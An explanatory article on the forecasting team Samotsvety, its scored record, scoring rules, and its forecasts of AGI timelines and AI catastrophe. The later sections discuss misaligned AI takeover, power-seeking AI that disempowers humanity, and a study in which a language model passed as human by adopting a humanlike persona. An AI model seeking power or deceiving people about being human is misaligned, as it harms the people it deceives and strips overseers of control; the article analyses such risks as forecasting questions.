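# Samotsvety's AI forecasts and The Scaling Era: the work of Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech outside Arb Research

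## The two founders and Samotsvety's record on questions that were scored

Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech founded the research consultancy Arb in 2021, according to its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. That movement tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and AI risk is one of its leading concerns. The entry says Arb does original research, evidence reviews and large data projects, mostly on forecasting, artificial intelligence and pandemic preparedness. Outside Arb, Yagudin co-founded Samotsvety, a forecasting team that has published probabilities for when general AI will arrive and whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Leech and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote *The Scaling Era* (2025), a book based on interviews with people who make AI.

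Yagudin runs Arb and forecasts under the handle @yagudin. The forum's entry *Samotsvety Forecasting* lists him, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland as the team's main founders. Sempere is a programmer and independent researcher, and Lifland works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In a passage reprinted in Samotsvety's *Media mentions*, the German magazine Spektrum reported that the group uses only public information and quoted Yagudin as saying that one small observation often outweighs a thousand facts.

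Leech has a PhD in AI from the University of Bristol, though his Foresight Institute profile, *Gavin Leech*, lists the PhD's topics as epidemiology, metascience (the study of how research gets done) and machine learning. He was a 2024 fellow at the International Strategy Forum. He is not on Samotsvety's list of members, so the forecasting record below belongs to Yagudin and his teammates.

### From three forecasters to sixteen

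Samotsvety began on CSET-Foretell, a public website where the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, collected probability forecasts of events in technology and security policy. Foretell later became INFER, which a University of Maryland laboratory ran with the software company Cultivate Labs, and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

For *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, Pineda (2020) asked the site's leading forecasters during the first season how they worked. Sempere was then in first place and Yagudin in the top 1%, though the site had scored only 20 questions. Each week the three teammates picked two questions, researched them separately, and met on Sunday for about an hour to argue over their estimates, which rarely matched. Sempere said he started from how often similar things had happened before, then adjusted for the particular case.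 When he had little history to go on, his rule of thumb was to give something that hadn't happened in the last *n* periods a 1/(*n*+1) chance of happening in the next. An event that hadn't happened in four weeks would get a 20% chance in the fifth. He revised his forecasts about once a week, mostly by less than five percentage points.

Most of the team's later members already had forecasting records when they joined, which suggests that the founders recruited from leaderboards. Molly Hickman, for example, came eighth on Foretell in its first season. Samotsvety's track-record page now lists sixteen people, and eight of them are superforecasters, the title that the Good Judgment projects give to their most accurate participants. The page does not describe Yagudin, Sempere or Lifland as superforecasters.

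### How the scores work

The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and what happened, where an event that occurred counts as 1 and one that didn't counts as 0. Over *N* forecasts it is the mean of those squares, as UVA Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out:

$$\frac{(p_1 - x_1)^2 + (p_2 - x_2)^2 + \dots + (p_N - x_N)^2}{N}$$

Here $p_1$ is the first forecast, $x_1$ is its outcome, and so on. A lower score is better. Lifland says that a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, superforecasters put 84% on no invasion and he put 55%. Their squared errors were therefore 0.84² = 0.71 and 0.55² = 0.30. Lifland's score was much better than the superforecasters', but slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50%.

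Statisticians call the score proper because forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

Cultivate Labs' sites, which include INFER and Good Judgment Open, add up the squared errors for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question this doubles the figures, to 1.41 and 0.61 in the Ukraine case, and makes the worst possible score 2.

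For the team leaderboard INFER also needs to compare forecasters with the crowd. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, give the formula that Cultivate Labs uses. In simplified notation, the score on one question is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(B_t - M_t\right)$$

where *T* is the number of days the question stayed open, $B_t$ is the forecaster's Brier score for day *t*, and $M_t$ is the median score of everyone with a forecast that day. The sum covers only the days on which the forecaster had a forecast in place. A negative result means better than the crowd.

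For example, a question might stay open for two days and resolve yes, with a median daily score of 0.625. A forecaster who says 75% has a daily score of 0.125, which is 0.5 better than the median. She gets −0.5 if she forecasts on both days, or −0.25 if she joins on the second day. Someone who says 25% on both days gets +0.5.

INFER's leaderboard scores are cumulative, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022). Sempere and Lawsen (2021) likewise report in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Foretell added up relative scores, while other contests averaged them. A forecaster's total therefore grows with the number of questions they answer, provided their forecasts keep beating the crowd.

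### Pooling the team's forecasts

When Samotsvety publishes a single number for the group, it often uses the geometric mean of odds. The team turns each probability into odds, takes the geometric mean and turns the result back into a probability. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, their odds are 1/99 and 1, the geometric mean is about 0.1005, and the pooled probability is about 9%. A plain average would give 25.5%.

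The gap between those two answers matters most for rare events. In odds, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a step as going from 33% to 50%, since each doubles the odds. One very low forecast can therefore lower the pooled forecast a lot. That helps if the forecaster at 1% knows something the others don't, but not if he is overconfident. In March 2022, eight forecasters estimated a Londoner's risk of dying in a nuclear explosion within a month. To guard against outliers, Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest estimates, and it published a figure of 24 in a million. For some later questions, the team used the forecast from the model it thought best instead of pooling.

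### The results on INFER

Samotsvety won the team competition in its first two seasons. An earlier copy of Samotsvety's page, with most profiles dated September 2022, has different totals for 2021 from the current one.

| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | INFER's "Pro Forecasters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | not listed |
| 2021, earlier version | −2.43 | −1.039 | 0.064 |
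| 2021, current version | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

The revision may be due to questions that resolved late, though neither version gives a reason. A single question cannot score below −2, so the total of −3.259 must combine scores from more than one question.

The best-known description of these results comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that the team won "by an absolutely obscene margin" and was "around twice as good as the next-best team". He put the second phrase in quotation marks, so he was repeating someone else's summary. Samotsvety reproduces the passage on its home page, and *Samotsvety Forecasts*, an index of his blog, dates it to 14 March 2022.

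"Around twice" fits only the earlier 2021 figures, in which Samotsvety's total is 2.3 times the runner-up's. In the current figures it is 3.7 times, and in 2020 it was nearly 15 times. None of these ratios measures how much more accurate the team was, because zero on this scale is the crowd's level and the totals depend on how many questions a team answers. If two teams each beat the crowd by 0.05 a question, roughly where Sempere and Lawsen place good forecasters, but one answers 40 questions and the other 20, their totals are −2 and −1. The first looks twice as good although the two are equally accurate. A ratio to the Pro Forecasters' earlier total of +0.064 would be meaningless, because it would divide a negative score by a positive one.

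The 2020 margin was also partly due to weak competition between teams. Hickman, forecasting alone, finished eighth that season with −0.529, a far larger lead over the crowd than the second-best team's −0.062. The three founders finished fifth, sixth and seventh, so each must have scored at least as well as Hickman, and their scores would total −1.587 or better. The team's −0.912 therefore can't be a plain sum of its members' scores. Perhaps an inactive member could move a rival team's score toward zero.

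The individual placings are better evidence, because the field was larger. One participant's history on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site shows 152 ranked forecasters in 2020 and 397 in 2021. Yagudin's profile lists him as 7th and 3rd in those seasons. The 3rd place may be out of date, because it matches an earlier version of the team page, while the current version lists the members' 2021 places as 1st, 2nd, 4th and 5th. By September 2022 Samotsvety members held the top four places of all time, and Vox later reported that the gap between them and fifth place was wider than the gap between fifth and tenth. All-time totals favour people who have answered many questions over several years. But answering more questions doesn't reliably help a forecaster who can't beat the crowd, and it's unlikely that four members of one small team reached the top by chance.

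### Forecasting for points

INFER's scores have a further problem, which involves Yagudin by name. Sempere and Lawsen proved that the Brier score no longer rewards honesty when it is weighted by participation.

Their example is a question with a 10% chance of resolving yes within two weeks, which otherwise resolves no after a year. If the event happens early, the site treats those two weeks as the whole life of the question. If it doesn't, the same two weeks make up only 2/52 of the score. A forecaster who opens at *p* and drops to zero after two weeks expects a penalty of

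$$0.1(1-p)^2 + 0.9\cdot\frac{2}{52}\,p^2$$

and minimises it by opening at about 74%, while believing 10%.

Yagudin seems to have understood this well. On a Foretell question about whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025, he commented, "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points." He added that a negative answer would probably take years to arrive, and that by then he wouldn't care about his score. Sempere and Lawsen cite this as an example of a forecaster who had stopped reporting his true probabilities. They note that one of them was on a team with him but did not share his "amoral maximizing perspective" to the same extent.

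One comment doesn't show how often he or his teammates did this, and anyone else on the site could have done the same. But it does mean that part of a lead on INFER can come from skill at using the scoring rule. Because scores are summed, forecasters are also tempted to enter a forecast on every question. Sempere and Lawsen show that even someone who knows nothing earns points by copying the crowd's average, if the site compares forecasters with the average of everyone's Brier scores. Schuler and colleagues describe a comparison with the median score instead, which doesn't guarantee this gain.

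### Good Judgment Open and the misses

Good Judgment Open, the public site from which Good Judgment recruits superforecasters, averages Brier scores, so answering more questions doesn't by itself improve a forecaster's score. Yagudin's score is 0.185, against a median of 0.275 for others on the same questions, a ratio of 0.67. Among the twelve team members with published ratios, only Jonathan Mann (0.63) and Tolga Bilge (0.65) do better.

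The ratio is more informative than the raw score because questions differ in difficulty. Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reported in 2026 that superforecasters led ForecastBench, a test for AI forecasters, with 0.086, and that the best language models scored 0.103. Yagudin's score is about 0.093 when halved to fit a 0-to-1 scale. That is between the two, but he answered different questions in different years, so the comparison means little.

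Scoring forecasters by their average gives them an incentive to skip hard questions. A theorem of Sempere and Lawsen implies that a forecaster with a halved score of 0.093 should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability is between roughly 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. Comparing forecasters with the median on the same questions removes much of this incentive, though they can still choose questions on which the crowd forecasts poorly.

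Samotsvety compiled this record itself, from leaderboards that readers must sign in to see, and parts of its page are hard to reconcile. For instance, Lifland's profile ranks him first in both of the first two INFER seasons, while the summary at the top places all three founders between fifth and seventh in 2020. The scored questions were mostly about geopolitics and technology, and most resolved within about twelve months. Sempere and Lawsen note that Cultivate Labs' platforms rarely ran questions longer than two years. So the record provides a good deal of evidence about the team's skill at forecasting near-term events, but much less about its skill at forecasting events decades away.

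The team does publish failures. One forecaster gave an 81% chance that the US Supreme Court, in *Moore v. Harper*, would reject the theory that state legislatures can set the rules for federal elections without review by state courts, and would overturn the North Carolina court's ruling. The justices rejected the theory but upheld the ruling. The squared error on his chosen outcome was 0.66. A well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong on about one in five such forecasts, so the miss alone proves little, but he rejected that excuse in his post-mortem. He argued that if every failure is bad luck, no forecast can ever be wrong. He blamed a base rate that didn't fit the case closely enough, poor adjustment for the details, and cognitive bias.

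Jason Matheny, who ran forecasting research for US intelligence before he became head of the RAND Corporation, told Vox that he admired the team's habit of scoring itself, which he called "really rare institutionally". Some of Samotsvety's successes deserve as much caution as its failures. It reached fourth place on the betting site Insight Prediction through one large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine. At Lifland's estimate of 45%, that bet would have been attractive at any price under 45 cents on the dollar, and one win isn't enough to tell whether 45% was right.

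### Samotsvety against the superforecasters

Lifland has argued that the team is better than superforecasters in general, and probably more so on AI. In an online discussion, he gave as his main reason the INFER leaderboard, where he, Sempere and Yagudin held three of the top four places and no superforecaster had done better. He also cited two cases, Ukraine and the Delta wave of COVID-19, in which he had thought beforehand that a superforecaster aggregate was wrong. For Delta, superforecasters gave a 14% chance that the seven-day figure for daily cases would pass 140,000 and a 2% chance that it would pass 210,000. It peaked at about 150,000, so the 14% forecast did badly and the 2% forecast did very well, although Lifland had thought 2% far too low at the time. He conceded that the Delta case was weak evidence.

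Another participant suspected that the question was unrepresentative, because he had followed COVID closely and found the question easy. He argued that anyone who looks for cases where an expert group is obviously wrong will find some, so a fair test would fix the list of questions in advance. Lifland replied that he hadn't had many predictions to pick from, since he had looked at the superforecasters' public dashboard on only 25 to 50 days and it showed about five at a time. He also asked why an easy question that superforecasters got wrong should count in their favour. The critic agreed that his own confidence at the time was further evidence for Lifland's point.

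His objection to the selection still stands, since two remembered cases can't establish a general ranking. A superforecaster who joined the discussion explained the lapses differently, saying that superforecasters don't always try hard because nobody rewards them for digging deeply into every question. He thought Samotsvety was close to an ideal group in that respect, but noted that it lacked the sophisticated pooling algorithms and the diversity of Good Judgment and of Metaculus, another large forecasting site. If he is right, the team's advantage may come more from effort per question than from talent, and it would shrink on questions that members spend only an hour on.

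The INFER comparison, Lifland's best evidence, covers only superforecasters who took part in INFER. Most superforecaster predictions are private, so outsiders have little evidence for judging the others. Lifland agreed that a comparison on questions chosen in advance would be better, and said he would be excited to see a tournament between Samotsvety, the superforecasters and any other interested team.

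## Forecasts of when general AI will arrive

Samotsvety published two sets of forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), four months apart. Lifland collected the first in September 2022, after a commenter asked for the team's numbers and the FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, sent its own questions. Eleven members answered, and Samotsvety reported a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. It also reported an 81% chance by 2100 of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did.

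Lifland pooled the answers after dropping the highest and lowest. Individual answers ranged from 10% to 70% for AGI within 20 years and from 45% to 99.5% for TAI by 2100. Unlike the AGI questions, the TAI question assumed that no catastrophe would come first. This may be one reason why someone put TAI by 2100 at 99.5% while no one put AGI by 2100 above 80%.

In January 2023 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked Samotsvety for new numbers for a review of AI forecasts. Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) published eight individual forecasts in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*. On average, the forecasters gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. They also gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, which averaged 2026, 2041 and 2164. Two of them gave no year for 90% because they thought a disaster might prevent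 AGI from ever arriving.

### Two definitions of AGI

The FTX Foundation defined AGI in economic terms. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) asked readers to imagine that for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. By their definition, AGI has arrived once AI systems transform the world about as profoundly as that would, even if they don't replace every worker. AI that caused human extinction would count automatically. Beckstead's estimates were lower than Samotsvety's, at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100.

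For the update, the team instead adapted a Metaculus question about the Turing test, in which judges talk with an AI and with humans and try to tell them apart. The test is "adversarial" when the judges try hard to identify the AI and the humans try hard to show that they are human.

| | September 2022 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 11 | 8 |
| AGI arrives when | AI transforms the world as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would | someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts |
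| Test of success | size of the transformation | at least half the judges rate the AI as more human than at least a third of the human participants |
| 20-year forecast | 32% by late 2042 | 50% by 2041, on average |
| Forecast for 2100 | 73% | 81% |

"Top 5%" means someone who answers general and specialist questions better than 95% of the population.

It isn't obvious which of these milestones should come first. A forum commenter, aogara, pointed out that an AI able to pass the test might still be too expensive to replace workers, or regulators might not let it. But judges might also find ways to spot a machine long after AI had transformed the economy. Yagudin and his co-authors had seen this second problem and told forecasters to follow the definition "in spirit" rather than to the letter. Yagudin gave aogara the same answer. The commenter accepted it but thought that people treat AGI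 too much as one thing, when economic impact and danger could arrive at different times, and that economic growth would be easier to check. Sempere objected that GDP misses much of the value of new technology such as Wikipedia.

The difference between the two surveys therefore reflects both a change of opinion and a change of question, and nobody published answers under both definitions, which would have separated the two. Yagudin and colleagues called the old figures "a bit lower" than the new ones, which is fair for 2100 but understates the change for late 2042. The old figure for that date was 32%, while a straight line between the new averages for 2030 and 2050 gives slightly over 50%.

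The team attributed the difference to a change of mind and didn't mention the new definition among its reasons. Members had spent more time on the subject, including on whether they were hearing a biased selection of arguments. Some still gave weight to sceptical estimates based on how long researchers have tried to build AGI without success, but the group as a whole now relied more on thinking through the coming years one by one, including the chance of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. They had also used the latest AI systems a good deal and seen Microsoft negotiate to invest billions more in OpenAI. These are all plausible reasons to expect AGI sooner, but it's unclear how much of the 18-point rise they explain.

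### Why the same forecasts give 2038, 2041 and 2043

The average 50% date of 2041 is later than six of the team's eight individual dates, which were 2034, 2035, 2037, 2037, 2039, 2039, 2050 and 2060. The median is 2038, and the two late forecasts pull the mean up to 2041. Another commenter, EdoArad, argued for averaging the logarithms of the waiting times, since a forecaster is about as likely to overestimate the wait by a factor of two as to underestimate it by the same factor. Counting from 2023, that method gives about 2040.

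Epoch's figure is 2043 because it pooled the forecasters' probabilities, whereas the team had averaged their dates. David Atkinson, who did the calculation, described it under the forum post. He fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve often used for waiting times, to each forecaster's stated years and probabilities, giving eight curves for the probability that AGI has arrived by a given year. He pooled these using the geometric mean of odds, and the pooled curve reaches 50% in 2043.

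Both steps seem to push the date back. The team's pooled probabilities, 30% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, already suggest a 50% date of around 2042. Fitting the curves lowers those probabilities to 28% and 60%, which accounts for roughly the remaining year. The method distorts the extremes more. A gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that AGI may never arrive, and Epoch AI got 89% by 2100, compared with the team's 81%. Its curve also reaches 10% in 2024, although no member had named a year before 2025. Epoch warned that the extrapolation was partly subjective and would miss some of what the forecasters believed.

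Other writers have nevertheless repeated the refitted number as the team's own. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, credits Samotsvety with forecasting about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. It also says the team used Metaculus's four-part definition of AGI, which includes robotics, but the team used the Turing test.

### How much Epoch's staff trusted the forecast

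Epoch's 2023 review compared five judgment-based forecasts and five based on explicit models. Eight staff members weighted the judgment-based forecasts by how likely they thought each source was to be well calibrated on this problem. Samotsvety got the largest average weight (0.40), followed by Metaculus (0.23), the researcher Ajeya Cotra (0.17), the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky (0.12) and a 2022 survey of AI researchers (0.08). Individual weights for Samotsvety ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, and three of the eight staff members ranked another source first.

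The 0.40 measures how much the staff trusted the forecast relative to four alternatives, not the probability that it was right. It can't measure accuracy, because nobody had yet been able to check a forecast of AGI against the event. The staff knew the team's record, but that record came mostly from questions that resolved within a year. Epoch also had ties to the team. It had requested the forecast, and it thanked Yagudin for commenting on the review.

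Whether to trust judgment-based forecasts at all mattered more than how to weight them against each other. Epoch's combined judgment-based forecast has a median of 2045, and its combined model-based forecast has a median of 2089.

### Would AI researchers' opinions have changed the forecast?

Samotsvety's members also differed over the survey of AI researchers that Epoch's staff weighted lightly. When a reader asked whether a strong expert consensus against AGI by 2070 would move the forecasts by ten percentage points, Yagudin answered that he does take researchers' views into account. He cited a survey of specialists in natural language processing, the field that produced language models. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve any important practical problem in their field, which surprised him and moved him somewhat towards later dates. In the same survey,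 57% considered recent large models a significant step towards AGI, and he said a much higher or lower figure would have moved him too. He would also look at the researchers' reasons, and he thought new findings about how performance improves with scale could shift his forecast by 10%.

Lifland gave such surveys little weight. He thought most AI experts had "incoherent and poor views" on the question because they don't see forecasting powerful AI as their job. He put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 80%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. A survey alone would lower his estimate to 70% only if the experts put the chance at about 25% and were fairly consistent, or at about 10% and were as incoherent as before.

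A 2023 survey described by 80,000 Hours supports the complaint about incoherence. Researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047, but only a 20% chance that it would automate all occupations by 2079. Their dates have also been too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored a range of predictions against 18 months of progress. He reports that in December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

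By the same evidence, Lifland was probably wrong to rank superforecasters above AI experts at forecasting AI risk, since Todd found that superforecasters underestimated progress more than the experts did. Yagudin's move towards later dates also looks like a mistake in hindsight, although progress since then has come from new training methods as well as from scale.

### The forecast in December 2026

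Samotsvety's forecasters gave, on average, a 10% chance that AGI would arrive by 2026. AGI hasn't arrived by the economic definition. Todd noted in October that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

The Turing test is harder to judge, since language models have passed versions of it. In *Large language models pass the Turing test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had interrogators talk to a human and an AI at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. Each interrogator compared the AI with one person, so this rate would exceed the pass mark in Samotsvety's definition.

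The rest of the set-up was much easier for the AI than the definition requires. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts, describes five-minute rounds in which 284 participants took random roles, so the human rivals were ordinary participants without experts to help them. Participants who said they knew more about language models were not consistently better at the task, which is some evidence that better-informed judges would not have caught the AI. But people who rate their own knowledge highly aren't necessarily experts, and five minutes leaves little time to probe.

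Other recent results depend heavily on the rules:

- A language model passed in Finnish in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), an experiment that 36 people completed. Judges sent written questions and could decide after three.
- In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models held group discussions in which everyone was both judge and respondent. The models passed for human only some of the time.
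- With spoken conversation, human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) were right 73% of the time overall, and 84% of the time when the dialogue involved a machine.

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) uses a stricter version of the test, which requires at least two hours of conversation and judges who are experts on AI. In October 2025 the site's estimate was May 2029, but that was before this year's progress.

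None of these experiments tested an AI against a top-5% human with experts on call. That doesn't settle the forecast, because the definition requires only a system *capable* of passing, and such a system could exist before anyone ran the test. The instruction to read the definition "in spirit" also leaves nobody with the authority to say when AGI has arrived. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, raises a more severe form of this problem with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review that predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

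If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of the year, the 10% forecast will have done well, but so would any lower number. Whether the team expected AGI sooner or later than other forecasters is more informative. In 2022 a panel of 33 superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2048 at 25%, under a definition that included robotics, while Samotsvety's members put the chance by 2030 at 31%. Todd's results suggest that the team was right to expect faster progress than the superforecasters did, though they can't show that 31% was correct.

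In 2023, a reader asked Yagudin for forecasts one year ahead, which could have made the team's views on AI easier to test. He replied that he had recorded some loose expectations about the next generation of language models but didn't intend to share them on the forum. When 80,000 Hours revised its review in 2026, it still relied on the January 2023 update for Samotsvety's view.

Lifland, however, has kept publishing dates with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. By comparison, the 2023 averages imply only about a 23% chance that AGI will arrive between the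 end of 2026 and 2030, if it hasn't arrived earlier. Lifland took part in the 2023 discussion, but its eight forecasts are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how much his own has changed since.

His group's new dates rest largely on one report by the independent evaluator METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, AI Futures Project had said that its timelines had hardly changed. Because the new dates moved so far on one uncertain estimate, they could easily move again.

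Other forecasters still expect AGI much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives at all. According to Lee, the survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. This is arguably a lower bar than automating all white-collar work, so the definitions can't explain why these dates are about twenty years later than Lifland's. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since METR's report came out six months after the survey closed.

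## Forecasts of AI takeover and mass death

In Lifland's September 2022 survey of the team, Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, meaning that AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend would take power from humanity. This forecast was conditional on no catastrophe occurring before "APS-AI", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term for AI with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The team also gave a 38% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if someone developed AGI by 2070, with answers from 4% to 98%. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's future potential.

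The 38% can't be compared directly with the 25%, because it is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, while the 25% accounts for the chance that nobody builds APS-AI this century. The 38% also covers every way AI could cause an existential catastrophe, including misuse by people, and has no end date. The two forecasts still look compatible. The team put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 73%, and 73% of 38% is about 28%, slightly more than the 25% for takeover alone.

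The forecasters prepared by discussing Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* section by section over a few weekly meetings. Most had at least read it, though those short of time may only have skimmed it or watched a presentation. Carlsmith breaks the danger into steps and multiplies their probabilities. The first four steps, from APS-AI becoming feasible (65%) to some deployed systems seeking power in ways that do enormous damage, have a combined probability of about 14%. Further steps bring his estimate of existential catastrophe by 2070 down to 5%. Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism, but almost everyone on the team put the chance of AI disempowering humanity by 2070 at 5% or more, and many put it at 10% or more.

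Lifland again dropped the highest and lowest answers, which made little difference. If the published ranges include the answers he dropped, putting them back would raise the 25% to about 27% and the 38% to about 42%.

A bigger problem is that the forecasters didn't publish their reasons. Lifland said they didn't have time to write them up, so readers can't tell whether the forecaster who gave 3% and the one who gave 91.5% disagreed about AI or just about what counts as a takeover. Lifland explained his own 35% estimate elsewhere, and said that further thought could move it anywhere from 10% to 90%.

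### The five who were not committed effective altruists

Some members had joined through social connections, which Lifland said made the team more EA-leaning than it otherwise would have been. He therefore separately pooled the forecasts of the five members who had not been highly engaged in EA before joining.

| Question | All eleven | The five |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover by 2100, if no catastrophe comes before APS-AI | 25% | 14% |
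| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% |
| TAI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes first | 81% | 86% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |

The five were less worried than the whole team but slightly more confident that transformative AI would arrive this century, so their lower risk estimates can't come from doubting that powerful AI is possible. The five are also included in the eleven, so the table understates the disagreement. Ignoring the trimming, the other six must have averaged around 40% for takeover.

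Five people can't show much more than that. If Lifland trimmed their answers in the same way, each figure in the right-hand column rests on only three forecasts. If all three had put takeover at 14%, changing one to 40% would raise the pooled figure to 21%. The split also can't show whether joining EA makes people worry about AI or worrying about AI leads them to join EA. And the five aren't outsiders, since they belonged to the same team and several have become more involved in EA since joining. Still, 14% is high, so committed effective altruists can't be the only reason for the team's pessimism.

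### A million deaths within ten years

In October 2024 Samotsvety published forecasts with a much nearer deadline. Seven forecasters estimated the chance that each of several dangers would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. They put AI at 10%, behind war (23%) and natural pandemics (22%).

Six of them gave a number for AI: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The geometric mean of their odds is

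$$\left(\frac{0.01}{0.99}\cdot\frac{0.02}{0.98}\cdot\frac{0.10}{0.90}\cdot\frac{0.16}{0.84}\cdot\frac{0.35}{0.65}\cdot\frac{0.40}{0.60}\right)^{1/6} \approx 0.108$$

Odds of 0.108 are a probability of 9.7%. A plain average would give 17.3%. The difference is mostly due to the two lowest forecasts. Without them, the pooled figure would be 23%. The team didn't drop the extreme forecasts this time, but doing so would only have raised the result to 11%.

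One forecaster's comment gives the steps behind what must be the 40%. It starts from a 40% chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within ten years. If superintelligence arrives, the chance of a million deaths is 70%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20%:

$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40$$

So even for the most worried forecaster, three-tenths of the danger has nothing to do with superintelligence.

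That 70% includes wars fought with AI as well as misuse and takeover. The team's rules let a single event count under several headings, so the probabilities can't be added up. For example, an AI-designed bioweapon used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. At least one forecaster was unsure whether a war caused by AI should count under AI, so the six may not all have been answering the same question.

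The 10% doesn't show that the team became less worried after 2022, because a million deaths is a different event from a takeover, which might kill few people, and only four forecasters took part both times. Yagudin was among the eleven forecasters in 2022, but in 2024 Sempere thanked him only for comments. No such catastrophe has happened so far, but that barely tests the forecast, since a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be only about 2% in the first two.

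### Metaculus's much lower estimate

A reader of the 2022 forecasts asked why 25% was about ten times Metaculus's estimate of 2% to 2.5%. Part of the reason is probably that the two estimates were for different events. Hadshar, who wrote up forecasts of AI risk with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists two Metaculus figures for 2100: a 3.99% chance that an AI failure reduces the human population by more than 10%, and a 1.9% chance that it reduces the population by more than 95%. The reader's figure is close to the second, so it was most likely for near-extinction, whereas AI systems could take power from humanity and leave most people alive.

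Lifland replied that he gave Metaculus little weight on AI because its users had an incentive to make shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. Metaculus also pools the forecasts of anyone who opens an account, whereas Samotsvety picks its members. But Lifland warned readers not to overestimate the precision of his own team's forecasts.

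Another participant mentioned a joke about such questions, that nobody loses points for being wrong if the world ends. Ordinary scoring doesn't work here, because a forecaster who calls extinction impossible will never lose points for it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around this problem in a tournament it ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks) made individual forecasts and then revised them in teams. Each team wrote up its arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good ones. For questions about years after 2030, it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for correctly predicting what the other superforecasters and experts will say.

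Lifland's complaint about shallow forecasts applies much less here, but the superforecasters' estimates were far below Samotsvety's. These are the medians:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
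| The same, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. That would favour the low estimates if people who are better at predicting other forecasters are also better at predicting the distant future, but nobody knows whether they are. Superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting each other. Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

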